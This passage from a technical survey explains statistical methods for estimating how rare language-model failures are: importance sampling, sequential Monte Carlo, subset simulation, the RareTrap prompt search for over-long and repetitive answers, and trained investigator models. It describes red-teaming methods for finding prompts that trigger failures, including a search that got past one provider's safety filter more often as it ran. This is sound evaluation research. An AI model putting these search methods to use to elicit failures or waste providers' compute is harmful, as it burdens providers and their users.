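At d = 100, the log-weight is normally distributed under the proposal, with mean −12.5 and standard deviation 5. A typical draw therefore has a weight of about four millionths. Half of the total weight belongs to draws with log-weights above 12.5, which is five standard deviations above the mean, and only one draw in 3.5 million is that high. In a run of 10,000 draws, the mean weight would typically be about 0.15 instead of 1, and the ESS would be below ten. The true second moment implies a far lower ESS, about 10⁻⁷, but an ESS computed from a sample cannot fall below 1.

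A usable estimate needs at least 7 × 10¹⁰ draws if judged by its variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the real threshold is much lower. It depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), the average log-weight over the target. When log-weights over the target stay close to that average, about exp(KL) draws are necessary and sufficient. In the example, each coordinate contributes 1/8, so KL is 12.5 at d = 100 and the threshold is e^12.5, or about 270,000 draws. The second moment is so much larger because it comes almost entirely from draws ten standard deviations above the mean, which no real run would contain. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) shows that both figures are useful, because the divergence that sets the threshold depends on which averages researchers want to estimate.

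The figure of 270,000 draws is only rough. The log-weights over the target have a standard deviation of 5, and the theorem leaves a margin of about that size in the exponent, so the number needed could be anywhere from 1,800 to 40 million. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) close this gap in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. They prove that, over a sequence of ever harder problems, the estimate converges if and only if the weight of a random draw from the target becomes negligible compared with the number of draws. In the example, half of the target's probability lies where the weights exceed 270,000, so the estimate would still be poor with that many draws. The share of the target with weights greater than the number of draws falls to 5% only at about a billion draws.

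For a rare failure, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace the target with the event posterior. Under brute-force sampling, every failing draw has the same ratio, 1/p, so exp(KL) is 1/p and the theorem gives the familiar sample size of about 1/p. Beh and colleagues prove that at least a fraction exp(−KL) of a proposal's draws are failures, so a proposal with a small divergence produces failures often.

One way to avoid exponential growth is to make the weight depend on the average of the d ratios instead of their product. Zanella and Roberts (2018) do this in *Scalable Importance Tempering and Bayesian Variable Selection* by flattening the distribution of one coordinate at a time. With a suitable choice of flattened distribution, the variance of the weights is at most 1 in any dimension. But the method needs the exact distribution of each coordinate given all the others. For prompts scored by a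 judge, this could mean a query for every possible token at every position.

### Ten small steps

Now let the means move from 0 to 0.5 in ten steps of 0.05. Each step's correction has a second moment of e^0.25, or about 1.28, which keeps the ESS at 78% of N. Suppose also that the moves are perfect, replacing every particle after each step with an independent draw from the current target. The ten corrections are then independent, and their product has a second moment of e^2.5, or about 12, compared with 7.2 × 10¹⁰ for the single jump. With T equal steps, the second moment of the product is e^(25/T).

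Resampling reduces the error further. Without it, each particle keeps the product of all its weights, and the second moments multiply. With resampling after every step, the errors of the steps approximately add. A formula from Syed and colleagues gives the squared relative error of the normalising constant, which in red teaming would be the quantity behind the failure probability. For the example it is approximately

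T × (e^(25/T²) − 1)/N

| Steps | ESS kept at each step | Particles for a 10% error, no resampling | Particles for a 10% error, resampling at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7.2 × 10¹² | 7.2 × 10¹² |
| 5 | 37% | 14,700 | 860 |
| 10 | 78% | 1,120 | 285 |
| 25 | 96% | 170 | 100 |
| 100 | 99.8% | 28 | 25 |

With resampling, the total work levels off at about 2,500 particle updates, which researchers can divide between steps and particles almost as they like. Using more particles and fewer steps suits parallel hardware, because the steps must run one after another.

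Beskos, Crisan and Jasra (2011) prove a version of this without perfect moves in *On the Stability of Sequential Monte Carlo Methods in High Dimensions*. Earlier researchers had conjectured that high-dimensional problems would need a prohibitive number of intermediate steps. With d steps for d dimensions and a fixed number of particles N, the ESS settles at a random value between 1 and N as d grows, instead of collapsing. The total computation is of order Nd², because each of the N particles has d coordinates to update at each of the d steps. Resampling a fixed number of times, regardless of d, can bring the ESS as close to N as desired.

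They also show that without resampling, the critical number of steps is of order d. If the number of steps grows more slowly than d, the ESS collapses, and if it grows faster, the ESS approaches N. The example has the same threshold. With d steps and perfect moves, the second moment of the product is e^0.25 in every dimension.

The proof assumes that the target's coordinates are independent and identically distributed, and that the moves update each coordinate separately. The moves must also mix quickly at every temperature, so that a particle's position soon barely depends on where it started. Beskos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs sequential Monte Carlo for such a target, but they expect the analysis to be relevant to more general ones. A severity score for text is much further from these assumptions, because whether a prompt causes a failure usually depends on how its words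 combine.

### The global barrier

Dimension is only one reason why a target can change quickly along the path. Syed and colleagues measure the change directly. On the path p(x)f(x)^λ, their local barrier is the standard deviation of log f(x) under the target at λ. The global barrier, Λ, adds this up over the whole path:

Λ = ∫ SD_λ(log f) dλ

In the example, log f is half the sum of 100 independent numbers, each with variance 1, so its standard deviation is 5 at every λ. Since λ runs from 0 to 1, Λ is also 5. In d dimensions, Λ is ½√d.

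A small step that covers a length ℓ of the barrier has a second moment of about e^(ℓ²). Because the lengths are squared, one long step raises the second moment more than several short ones with the same total length, so the best schedule gives each step an equal share of Λ. With T steps, the second moment of the whole product is then about e^(Λ²/T), so without resampling, T has to grow as Λ² to keep it bounded. With resampling, T can grow as Λ if the number of particles also grows as Λ.

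To find such a schedule, Syed and colleagues first run the sampler with a rough one. They estimate the length each step covers as the square root of −log(ESS/N), computed from the incremental weights. They add up these lengths to get a curve of barrier against λ, then choose new values of λ so that the barrier rises by the same amount at each step. In the ten-step example, each step covers √0.25 = 0.5, and the total is 5. Rules that let the ESS fall by a fixed fraction at each step lead to nearly the same schedule when the steps are small. With a rule that keeps 80% of the ESS, like Liu's, each step covers a length of 0.47, so this example would need 11 steps.

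The analysis assumes perfect moves and independent particles. Syed and colleagues do not expect these assumptions to hold in practice, although their schedules worked well in experiments that severely violated them. The barrier can be very misleading when moves are poor, as in the earlier example with ten failing prompts in a million. There log f takes only two values, and the integral up to a very large λ is about 3.1, less than in the 100-dimensional example. By this measure the problem is easy, because perfect moves would jump from harmless prompts to failures as soon as the target required it. In most real runs, no initial particle fails, so the estimated barrier is zero.

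### Targets with several peaks

Suppose the target in 100 dimensions is an equal mixture of two peaks, one with every mean at 0.5 and the other with every mean at −0.5. Their centres are 10 units apart, and at λ = 1 small random moves would almost never take a particle from one to the other. Annealing from N(0,1) can still represent both peaks. About half of the initial draws have a positive sum and are closer to the first peak, and the rest are closer to the second. With 1,000 particles, the initial split is 500 to 500, give or take about 16. The two halves of the target are equally probable at every temperature, so particles only have to move within their own half.

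This argument underlies the fourth-power theorem of Han and colleagues. Their proof splits the error into an imbalance between peaks and errors in the shape of each peak. Moves correct the shape quickly at every temperature but correct the imbalance quickly only at high temperatures, so the sampler must get the balance right at the start. As the final inverse temperature increases, the number of temperatures grows linearly, the number of particles grows quadratically, and the running time at each temperature grows slightly faster than linearly. Multiplying these three rates gives roughly the fourth power.

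The original theorem covers bounded spaces with periodic boundaries. *Convergence of a Sequential Monte Carlo algorithm towards multimodal distributions on Rd* (Han, 2025) extends it to unbounded space, where the bound grows as the seventh power of the inverse temperature. *Convergence of Langevin AIS for multimodal distributions* (Agarwal, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studies annealed importance sampling, which keeps each particle's weight to the end and never resamples. For two equally deep valleys in a bounded space, the computation this method needs grows only as the square of the inverse temperature, and the expected ESS stays above a fixed fraction of N.

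These powers are upper bounds, so they cannot be used to rank the algorithms. For example, Agarwal and colleagues prove a much worse bound for a version of their sampler that normalises its weights at every step, but say the two versions perform comparably in practice.

The constants in front of the powers also depend on the dimension, and the proofs do not show how. Han and colleagues control these constants only in an idealised model, where the peaks differ in a few coordinates and the energy has a single valley in the rest. In that model, the number of temperatures must grow in proportion to the dimension d. Both later theorems still require that no peak's share of the probability become negligible, so they do not cover the ten failing prompts either.

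### A perfect ESS with half the target missing

The two-peak target also shows what the ESS cannot detect. Instead of annealing from the centre, let the proposal be N(0.5,1) in each coordinate, which matches the first peak exactly. The weight of a draw is

w(x) = ½ + ½ exp(−Σxⱼ)

Under this proposal, the sum of the 100 numbers has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, so the exponential term is negligible for almost every draw. In a run of 10,000 draws, the weights all equal 0.5 to within a few millionths, and the ESS is 10,000, its maximum, even though the draws miss half of the target. A draw lies nearer the second peak if its sum is negative, and the chance that any of the 10,000 does is 0.3%. Covering that peak would take around e^50, or 5 × 10²¹, draws.

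Repeating the run doesn't help much, since there is about a three in four chance that 100 such runs would all miss the second peak, and they would agree closely with one another. The mean weight of 0.5 reveals the problem here because the true mean is known to be 1. A red team estimating an unknown probability has no such value to compare with.

Other statistics based on the weights do no better in this case. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* proposes an ESS based on the KL divergence between the observed weights and equal weights, which is also 10,000 here. Chatterjee and Diaconis propose averaging the largest particle's share of the total weight over repeated runs, and accepting the sample size if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. Here the average is 0.0001. They acknowledge this limitation, giving the example of a target that puts half its probability on one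 of a great many points, all equally likely under the proposal.

They consider the estimated variance even less reliable. They prove that for any tolerance, there is a sample size by which any problem, however hard, will very probably pass the variance test, and that this size is the same for every problem. Their bound on this size is astronomically large, but the test can also mislead at ordinary sample sizes. In one experiment, they used 100 tosses of a fair coin to represent 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small for samples of up to a million, even when the actual error was large. The largest-share statistic did detect the problem in small samples in this experiment, because the weights were visibly uneven.

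### Slow moves

Annealing works in the first example only because the particles move. Suppose the sampler takes 100 steps in 100 dimensions without resampling, and each move leaves a particle's new position correlated with its old one.

| Correlation between successive positions | Final ESS as a share of N |
|---|---|
| 0 (perfect moves) | 78% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 0.9 | 1.4% |
| 0.95 | 0.04% |
| 1 (no movement) | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

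If the particles do not move, the small corrections multiply to the same weight as a single jump, however many there are. If they move slowly, each particle receives nearly the same correction many times, so its weight drifts far from the others. For a score that adds up over tokens, one accepted edit to a 20-token prompt gives a correlation of about 0.95 between the scores before and after, and rejected edits raise it.

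Beskos, Crisan and colleagues (2011) quantify the effect in *Error Bounds and Normalizing Constants for Sequential Monte Carlo in High Dimensions*. Under assumptions like those of the stability theorem, the squared relative error of the normalising constant estimate converges to C/N as d grows, where C increases exponentially with a variance that is larger when the moves mix more slowly.

With a fixed budget, adding temperatures can make the result worse. Han and colleagues tested a mixture of two peaks in 20 dimensions with 10,000 particles. They divided the 5,000 iterations in each run between the number of temperatures and the number of moves at each. Intermediate numbers of temperatures worked well. With too few, the jumps in temperature were too large. With too many, the particles made too few moves at each temperature to explore even their own peak, and most of the weight ended up on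 a few points.

If the sampler resamples, the ESS recorded at each step can stay high despite this failure. With closely spaced temperatures, it would stay high even if the population consisted of copies of a few initial draws.

### Peaks that change places

In that test, the wider peak had a standard deviation of 0.25 in each coordinate and 20% of the final probability, and the narrower one had a standard deviation of 0.2 and 80%. At high temperatures, width matters more than height, and the wider peak has 1.25^d times the volume of the narrower one in d dimensions. At a fifth of the final inverse temperature, the narrower peak has roughly 4% of the probability in 20 dimensions, or about 360 of 10,000 particles. With the same widths in 100 dimensions, its share would be about two in a hundred million.

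A population of 10,000 would then have no particle in the narrow peak while moves between the peaks are still easy. In 100 dimensions, the narrow peak's share reaches 1% only at about three quarters of the final inverse temperature, then climbs to 80%. In 1,000 dimensions, the same rise happens in the last 3% of the path. A finer schedule does not help, because particles in the wide peak cannot easily reach the narrow one. Their weights stay even, so the run ends with a high ESS even though it has missed 80% of the target.

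Physicists call such a switch a first-order phase transition if the average energy jumps at one temperature in the limit of a very large system. Chatterjee and Diaconis's sample-size formula for tempered distributions does not cover temperatures where this happens. Methods that exchange candidates between temperatures have the same difficulty. Han and colleagues cite a proof by Woodard, Schmidler and Huber that these methods slow down exponentially with dimension when the peaks have different variances.

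A search for severe failures can run into the same problem. Many loosely worded prompts might produce mildly harmful answers, while a few exact phrasings produce much worse ones. The exact phrasings would have substantial probability under the target only at a large λ, when the particles had already gathered around the loosely worded prompts.

### Loss of distinct ancestors

Resampling prevents a few particles from dominating the weights, but it also removes lines of descent. Even when all the weights are equal, drawing N particles independently from a population of N leaves out about 37% of the population. With 1,000 equally weighted particles, about 632 of the initial particles still have descendants after one round of resampling, 158 after ten and 19 after a hundred. Uneven weights speed up the loss.

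If moves mix quickly over the whole target, lost ancestors matter little, because copies of the same particle soon become nearly independent. Beskos and colleagues prove in their second paper that, as the dimension grows, any fixed group of particles becomes nearly independent between resampling times, even when the population size stays fixed.

When moves cannot cross between peaks, however, the number of particles in each peak depends entirely on how many descendants its original particles leave. In the symmetric two-peak example, each round of resampling changes the split at random. With 1,000 particles, the share in the first peak has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points around its true value of 50% after ten rounds, and about 15 points after a hundred. Small pockets can disappear altogether. A pocket that should hold 1% of the probability starts with about ten particles,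 and all ten lines die out in 18% of runs after ten rounds and in 82% after a hundred. The sampler then recovers the pocket only if a move happens to find it again.

Systematic resampling avoids this loss when the weights are equal, because its evenly spaced pointers select every particle once. Resampling less often also helps. In the ten-step example, a sampler that waits until the ESS falls below N/2 resamples three times, once after every third step. By Syed and colleagues' formula, this raises the squared relative error only from about 2.8/N to 3.6/N. The number of distinct initial ancestors is a useful addition to the ESS because, unlike the ESS, it does not return to N after resampling. A low count is a warning when moves are slow, but there may still be a peak that no ancestor reached even if the count is high.

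## Searching the prompts of a black-box model with RareTrap

Subset simulation is a form of sequential Monte Carlo that raises a severity threshold in stages instead of an inverse temperature. At each stage, particles that reach the threshold get equal weights and the rest get zero. Eshra and colleagues build on this method in RareTrap, which searches for prompts that make a language model give extremely long or repetitive answers, and estimates how probable such prompts are. RareTrap needs only the target model's responses, so it also works on commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

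### A small probability as a product of larger ones

Zuev (2015) explains the idea with coin tosses in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*. The chance of 20 heads in a row is about one in a million, so estimating it by brute force would take many millions of attempts. But it is the product of 20 conditional probabilities, each the chance of another head when every toss so far has been heads. Each is one half, which is easy to estimate.

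For a severity score S and a failure threshold τ, subset simulation introduces intermediate levels b₁ < b₂ < … < bₖ < τ and writes

P(S ≥ τ) = P(S ≥ b₁) × P(S ≥ b₂ | S ≥ b₁) × … × P(S ≥ τ | S ≥ bₖ)

The algorithm usually chooses the levels as it runs:

1. Draw N particles from the reference distribution and score them.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top 10% of particles reach.
3. Discard the other 90% and refill the population with random moves from the survivors, rejecting any move that ends below the level.
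4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 10% of the particles are failures.

If this takes k intermediate levels and n of the N final particles are failures, the estimated probability is 0.1ᵏ × n/N.

Bect, Li and Vazquez (2016), in *Bayesian subset simulation*, give an approximate formula for the squared relative error when the moves mix well. With T stages and a level probability p₀, it is

(T/N) × (1 − p₀)/p₀

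Estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ with p₀ = 0.1 takes six stages, and a 10% error requires 5,400 particles. With one evaluation per move, the total is 29,700 evaluations, compared with 10⁸ for brute force.

A smaller p₀ means fewer stages but a less reliable estimate at each one. For a fixed number of evaluations, the squared error is proportional to (1 − p₀)/(p₀(ln p₀)²). This expression equals 1.7 at p₀ = 0.1, 1.5 at 0.2 and 1.6 at 0.3, but 4.7 at 0.01, so any value between 0.1 and 0.3 is close to the best. The estimate is unbiased if the levels are fixed in advance. Choosing them from the particles adds a positive bias, which *Rare event probability estimation for groundwater inverse problems* (2024) describes as negligible compared with the random error once the population is large.

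In Zuev's main example, failure means that the sum of two normally distributed numbers exceeds 9, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. A run with 1,000 particles per level gave an estimate of 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰ after 9,100 evaluations. The problem is easy for the method because raising the score always moves a particle closer to failure.

### Equal weights and identical copies

When the weights are 0 or 1, the ESS equals the number of surviving particles, which makes it useless as a diagnostic. The algorithm sets each level so that 10% of particles survive, so with 1,000 particles the ESS is 100²/100 = 100 at every stage, even if all the survivors are copies of one prompt.

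Resampling produces such copies quickly. Without moves, 100 distinct particles remain after the first level, 10 after the second and one after the third. That last particle is the best of the initial 1,000 draws, and later levels could not improve on it.

### From neutrons to image classifiers

*Subset sampling method*, from the documentation of the statistics library OpenTURNS, traces the idea to Kahn and Harris, who published a technique called splitting in 1951 for problems in neutron physics. In 2001, Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced subset simulation in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*, for engineering problems such as the safety of tall buildings in earthquakes. Statisticians call a closely related algorithm adaptive multilevel splitting.

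In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues applied adaptive multilevel splitting to neural networks. For image classifiers, their reference distribution consists of small random changes to an image's pixels, and their severity score is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one. They first checked the method on a small network that predicts car collisions, for which formal verification had already determined whether each of 500 safety properties held. Of these, 172 had counterexamples, and splitting found one for each. Brute force with 10¹⁰ samples missed the eight rarest and took about 3 minutes per property, compared with 3 seconds for splitting.

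These runs used 10,000 particles and 1,000 moves per particle at each level, or ten million evaluations per level. For handwritten digits, 250 moves gave acceptable accuracy. Small colour photographs, which have about four times as many inputs, needed more moves for similar accuracy. Language models are far too slow for this many evaluations, so RareTrap makes only nine moves from each surviving particle at each level.

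### Turning Gaussian vectors into prompts

The standard move step for subset simulation works on lists of independent numbers, but prompts are sequences of tokens. RareTrap therefore searches a space of 200 numbers and converts each point into a prompt with the help of a surrogate, a language model that supplies a vocabulary and an embedding (a vector of numbers) for each token. In most of the experiments the surrogate is either the target model itself or Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model. The conversion has four steps:

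1. Draw a vector z of 200 independent numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, rotate z in a different way and map the result into the surrogate's embedding space.
3. Replace each of the 40 resulting points with the nearest token.
4. Join the tokens into a text and send it to the target model.

The formula for the point at position ℓ is

e_ℓ = μ + C^(1/2) Q R_ℓ z

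Here R_ℓ is the rotation for that position and Q maps 200 dimensions into the embedding space. The matrix C^(1/2) stretches the result to match the spread of the token embeddings, and μ is their mean. RareTrap draws Q and the rotations at random once, then keeps them fixed. Many vectors z lead to the same prompt, and the prompt's reference probability is their total probability. The distribution is therefore explicit, so other researchers can reproduce it and use it to test a different target model.

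Eshra and colleagues describe the prompts as short strings of characters from mixed scripts with no clear request. The prompts may look so unlike ordinary text partly because of a shrinkage that Eshra and colleagues derive but do not correct. With 4,096-dimensional embeddings, the points' average squared distance from the mean μ is only 200/4,096, or about 5%, of the token embeddings' average squared distance from it. This favours tokens whose embeddings lie close to the mean.

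### Nine moves in 200 dimensions

A move first adds a random amount between −w and w to each of the 200 numbers in turn. The sampler accepts each change with probability

min(1, exp((z_d² − z_d′²)/2))

where z_d is the old value and z_d′ the new one. It then converts the new vector into a prompt and queries the target model once. If the response is below the current level, the particle returns to its previous position.

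Accepting or rejecting each change separately matters in high dimensions. With w = 1, the sampler accepts about 80% of the individual changes. If it had to accept or reject all 200 together, it would accept about one attempt in 20,000. But each accepted move can alter all 40 tokens, because they all depend on the same z. RareTrap has no move that edits only one word.

RareTrap starts with w = 1 and adjusts it between levels, aiming for 30% of the new prompts to pass the current level. With 1,000 particles, the 100 survivors each start a chain of nine moves, which takes 900 queries per level. At w = 1 and 30% acceptance, the end of a chain still has a correlation of roughly 0.7 with its start. The 1,000 particles therefore contain less information than 1,000 independent ones, so the error formula understates the error.

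With each level, the population also descends from fewer of the first survivors. If survival were random, about 65 of the first 100 survivors would have descendants among the survivors of the second level, and about 49 would have descendants among those of the third. These numbers are lower if prompts inherit high scores from their ancestors.

### Over-long and repetitive answers

Eshra and colleagues tested two behaviours, over-long answers and repetition. An answer is over-long if it reaches 20,000 tokens, and generation stops three tokens later. The repetition score is 1 − D₂D₃D₄, where Dₙ is the number of distinct runs of n consecutive tokens divided by the total number of such runs. The failure threshold is 0.99. For example, if D₂, D₃ and D₄ are each 0.2, the score is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992.

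RareTrap begins with 200 random prompts. If at least 20 of them fail, it reports that share and stops. Otherwise it extends the sample to 1,000 and starts raising the level. A run therefore takes 200, 1,900, 2,800 or 3,700 queries, depending on how many populations it needs. These are the results with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate:

| Target model | Probability of an over-long answer | Queries | Probability of a repetitive answer | Queries |
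|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.00 | 200 | 1.00 | 200 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.39 | 200 | 0.45 | 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 200 | 0.23 | 200 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.090 | 1,900 | 0.074 | 1,900 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.072 | 1,900 | 0.050 | 1,900 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.018 | 1,900 | 0.064 | 1,900 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.016 | 1,900 | 0.023 | 1,900 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.0093 | 2,800 | 0.018 | 1,900 |
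| Qwen3-14B | 0.0039 | 2,800 | 0.0061 | 2,800 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.0013 | 2,800 | 0.057 | 1,900 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high reasoning effort) | 0.013 | 1,900 | not tested | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high effort) | 0.00034 | 3,700 | not tested | – |

At medium reasoning effort and a lower threshold of 6,000 tokens, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.00023, again after 3,700 queries. The open-weight models were deterministic, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used their providers' default random sampling, so the same prompt could produce answers of different lengths. The sampler can handle this by keeping each response with its prompt, so that the estimate averages over the model's random choices as well as over prompts.

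Nearly all the GPT-5.4 responses that reached the limit contained no visible text, because hidden reasoning had used up the budget. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts, but this share had fallen to about 30% by the fourth population.

Response length was a useful guide for the search. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the median response grew from 375 tokens in the first population to 739 among the newly accepted prompts in the second, and to the 20,003-token limit in the third. Prompts with moderately long answers therefore lead the search to prompts that fail. Answers that don't stop early tend to continue to whatever limit the researchers set. The last intermediate level in that run was only 1,267 tokens, yet 93% of the responses that passed it reached 20,000.

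The responses break down in several ways. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote that it was confused and needed to stop, then produced about 18,000 more tokens. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct correctly described its prompt as something like encoded text, then repeated one Korean syllable thousands of times and filled the rest of the answer with lion emoji.

### The same number of ordinary draws

Brute force would have been adequate for many of these estimates. In 16 of the 40 experiments on open-weight models (including runs with other surrogates), at least a tenth of the prompts caused the failure. For GPT-5.4, 1,900 ordinary draws would contain about 25 failures and give a relative error of 20%. The formula for subset simulation gives a relative error of about 13%, without accounting for correlated moves.

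The advantage is much clearer for rarer failures. At the medium-effort estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3,700 ordinary draws would yield 0.86 failures on average, with a 42% chance of finding none. If its moves mix well, subset simulation would have an error of about 17%. Ordinary sampling would need about 140,000 queries to match that.

Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with brute force in four configurations, two for each behaviour, and ran RareTrap five times in each. In all four, the average estimate fell within the brute-force 95% confidence interval, as did most individual estimates. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons cover, and say the study does not validate much smaller estimates.

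The results with higher thresholds suggest that the error of a single run can exceed the formula's estimate. Raising the length threshold cannot make failures more probable, since every answer that passes 32,768 tokens also passes 20,000. Yet the estimated probability rose from 0.0039 at 20,000 tokens to 0.0076 at 32,768 for Qwen3-14B, and from 0.0093 at 20,000 to 0.015 at 100,000 for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. The formula gives errors of 12% to 14% for these runs, too small to explain the increases. Slow moves or tied scores could be responsible. If the runs used different random matrices, the reference distribution would also have changed.

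Repeated runs can also agree because they all miss the same failure, as in the earlier two-peak example. Subset simulation can miss a rare prompt that triggers an endless answer if all similar prompts get one-line replies, because the first level discards those neighbours. OpenTURNS cites engineering counterexamples in which subset simulation fails to converge to the true failure probability, and advises analysts to use any physical knowledge of the system. Red teams rarely have comparable knowledge of how a language model's failures are distributed across prompts.

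### Tied scores

The formula 0.1ᵏ × n/N assumes that exactly a tenth of the particles pass each level, which can be false when several particles have the same score. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are longer than 275 tokens and another 300 have exactly 275. The top-10% cutoff falls at 275, and 350 particles pass. The formula multiplies by 0.1 although the true share is 0.35, so the final estimate is too low by a factor of 3.5. If the algorithm keeps only scores strictly above the level, 50 particles pass and the estimate is too high by a factor of 2.

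*Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* (Walter, 2015) shows that the usual estimator is inconsistent when there are ties, so it may not approach the true probability even with an unlimited number of particles. In RareTrap, ties occur when different vectors produce the same prompt or different prompts produce answers of the same length. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can bias the probability at each level and that RareTrap does not correct for them.

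Ties stalled the search in one of their sensitivity tests, which reduced z from 200 numbers to 100 and used Qwen3-14B as both target and surrogate. The successive length levels were 275, 275, 312, 569 and 626 tokens, so the second level did not advance. The true conditional probability of passing it was 1, but the formula would have used 0.1. In the corresponding test for repetition, two levels stalled. Each run took 5,500 queries, and the results table gives no probability for either. The shorter z probably made ties more common by drawing the points closer to the mean embedding, where more vectors lead to the same prompt.

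A simple improvement is to record the share of particles that actually passes each level, as Webb and colleagues' algorithm does. This removes the 3.5-fold error in the first example, but the search still cannot advance a level when all the top particles tie. One of Walter's three corrections handles that case by breaking ties at random. Each particle carries a random number between 0 and 1, and when two scores are equal, the particle with the larger number ranks higher. The resulting estimator has the same statistical properties as it would without ties. But the random numbers are unrelated to severity, so they don't guide the search towards failure within a large group of tied prompts.

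### A different surrogate gives a different probability

Eshra and colleagues report that changing the surrogate can shift an estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. The largest change in their main results is a factor of 59, for over-long answers from Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. The estimated share of prompts leading to such answers was 55% when the model was its own surrogate and 0.93% when Qwen3-0.6B supplied the embeddings. For repetitive answers from Qwen3.8-27B, replacing Qwen3-0.6B with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct reduced the estimate from 0.050 to 0.00088.

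These shifts arise because each surrogate defines a different distribution of prompts, and therefore a different failure probability, not because of sampling error. Prompt length and the choice of projection also affect the results. For Qwen3-14B with the Qwen3-0.6B surrogate, the estimated probability of an over-long answer fell from 0.010 with 20-token prompts to 0.00086 with 80-token prompts. In a separate test on 100 random vectors, a simpler projection that ignores the spread of the embeddings reduced Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2's median answer from the 20,003-token limit to 592 tokens.

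Eshra and colleagues argue that a well-aligned model should keep severe behaviour rare under every such distribution, and that one fixed surrogate gives a common basis for comparing models. Their data give this some support. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B ranked in the same order under both external surrogates, with Qwen3.8-27B more prone to over-long answers and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to repetition. But two models and two surrogates are too few to show that rankings are stable in general.

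Customers seldom send strings of unrelated characters, so the estimates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Attackers might send such strings to waste a provider's computing power, but then the failure's probability under random sampling is of limited use. Webb and colleagues argue that when an image classifier faces an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest harmful input may matter more than how common such inputs are.

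The failing prompts that RareTrap finds can still serve as tests. Eshra and colleagues suggest that developers could use them to correct a model and then estimate the same probability again. If developers train the model on these prompts, a lower estimate may show only that the model now handles strings from that one surrogate. The second measurement should therefore also use a surrogate that played no part in the training.

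## Trained investigator models as proposals over prompts

RareTrap searches among strings that hardly any customer would send. A language model makes a more natural proposal, because it writes fluent text and training can shift it towards prompts that make the target model fail. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call such a model an investigator in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. Several of them work at Transluce, a non-profit research lab that has since published two more systems of this kind.

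### Training an investigator, and how it collapses

The simplest task is to find a prompt x after which the target model produces a chosen text y. Generating y from a given x is easy, so Li and colleagues first run the target model, Llama-3.1 8B, on a million passages of web text and record how it continues each one. They then fine-tune a copy of the model to reconstruct the passage from the continuation.

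The fine-tuned investigator writes prompts on the right topic, but they seldom produce the exact text. The next stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). The investigator writes several prompts for each of 25,000 new texts, and training favours whichever of two prompts makes the text more probable. A penalty of strength β discourages large departures from the investigator's starting distribution p(x). In theory, the best investigator under this objective is

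g(x) ∝ p(x) × p(y|x)^(1/β)

where p(y|x) is the target model's probability of producing y after x. This is the annealed target from earlier, with p(y|x) as the severity score and λ = 1/β. At β = 1 it is the Bayesian posterior over prompts, the counterpart of the event posterior for a single text. Li and colleagues used β = 0.1, or λ = 10. The correspondence is loose, because DPO uses only which prompt did better and not by how much.

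A single strategy took over, as one would expect at such a large λ. Asking the target to repeat the text works very well, and some investigators learned to write little else. Li and colleagues measured the variety of the prompts by their entropy, the average of −log g(x), which fell from 0.90 to 0.40.

Their remedy is to train further investigators, each with a reward of

log p(y|x) − 0.5 × log g_prev(x)

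where g_prev is the average of the earlier investigators' distributions. Repetition prompts are probable under g_prev, so they now lose reward. The final proposal is a mixture of all four investigators. PE-SMC's fourth operator also adds components where the existing mixture is weak, but here each component is a whole language model. In these results, the scores are log-probabilities of the chosen text, so higher is better:

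| Investigator | Average score | Best of several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| Mixture of rounds 1–4 | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

Round 2 produced a new strategy of supplying factual context in a table, but its prompts were on average less successful than those of the fine-tuned model. The mixture has the best top score because different texts need different strategies. Its reported entropy is exactly the average of the four rounds' entropies, so it doesn't include the variety gained by combining them.

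The penalty can fail when an investigator's prompts become too similar. In another experiment, some investigators had such low entropy that they didn't work as a penalty for the next round, probably because slightly reworded prompts avoided it. Li and colleagues instead used an earlier checkpoint whose prompts were more varied.

### Success rates for hallucinations and aberrant behaviour

Most failures are kinds of behaviour rather than exact texts. For a behaviour described in words, Li and colleagues train one model to write a response that would show the behaviour, and a second to write a prompt to elicit that response. Training a single model directly on a judge's verdict worked much worse.

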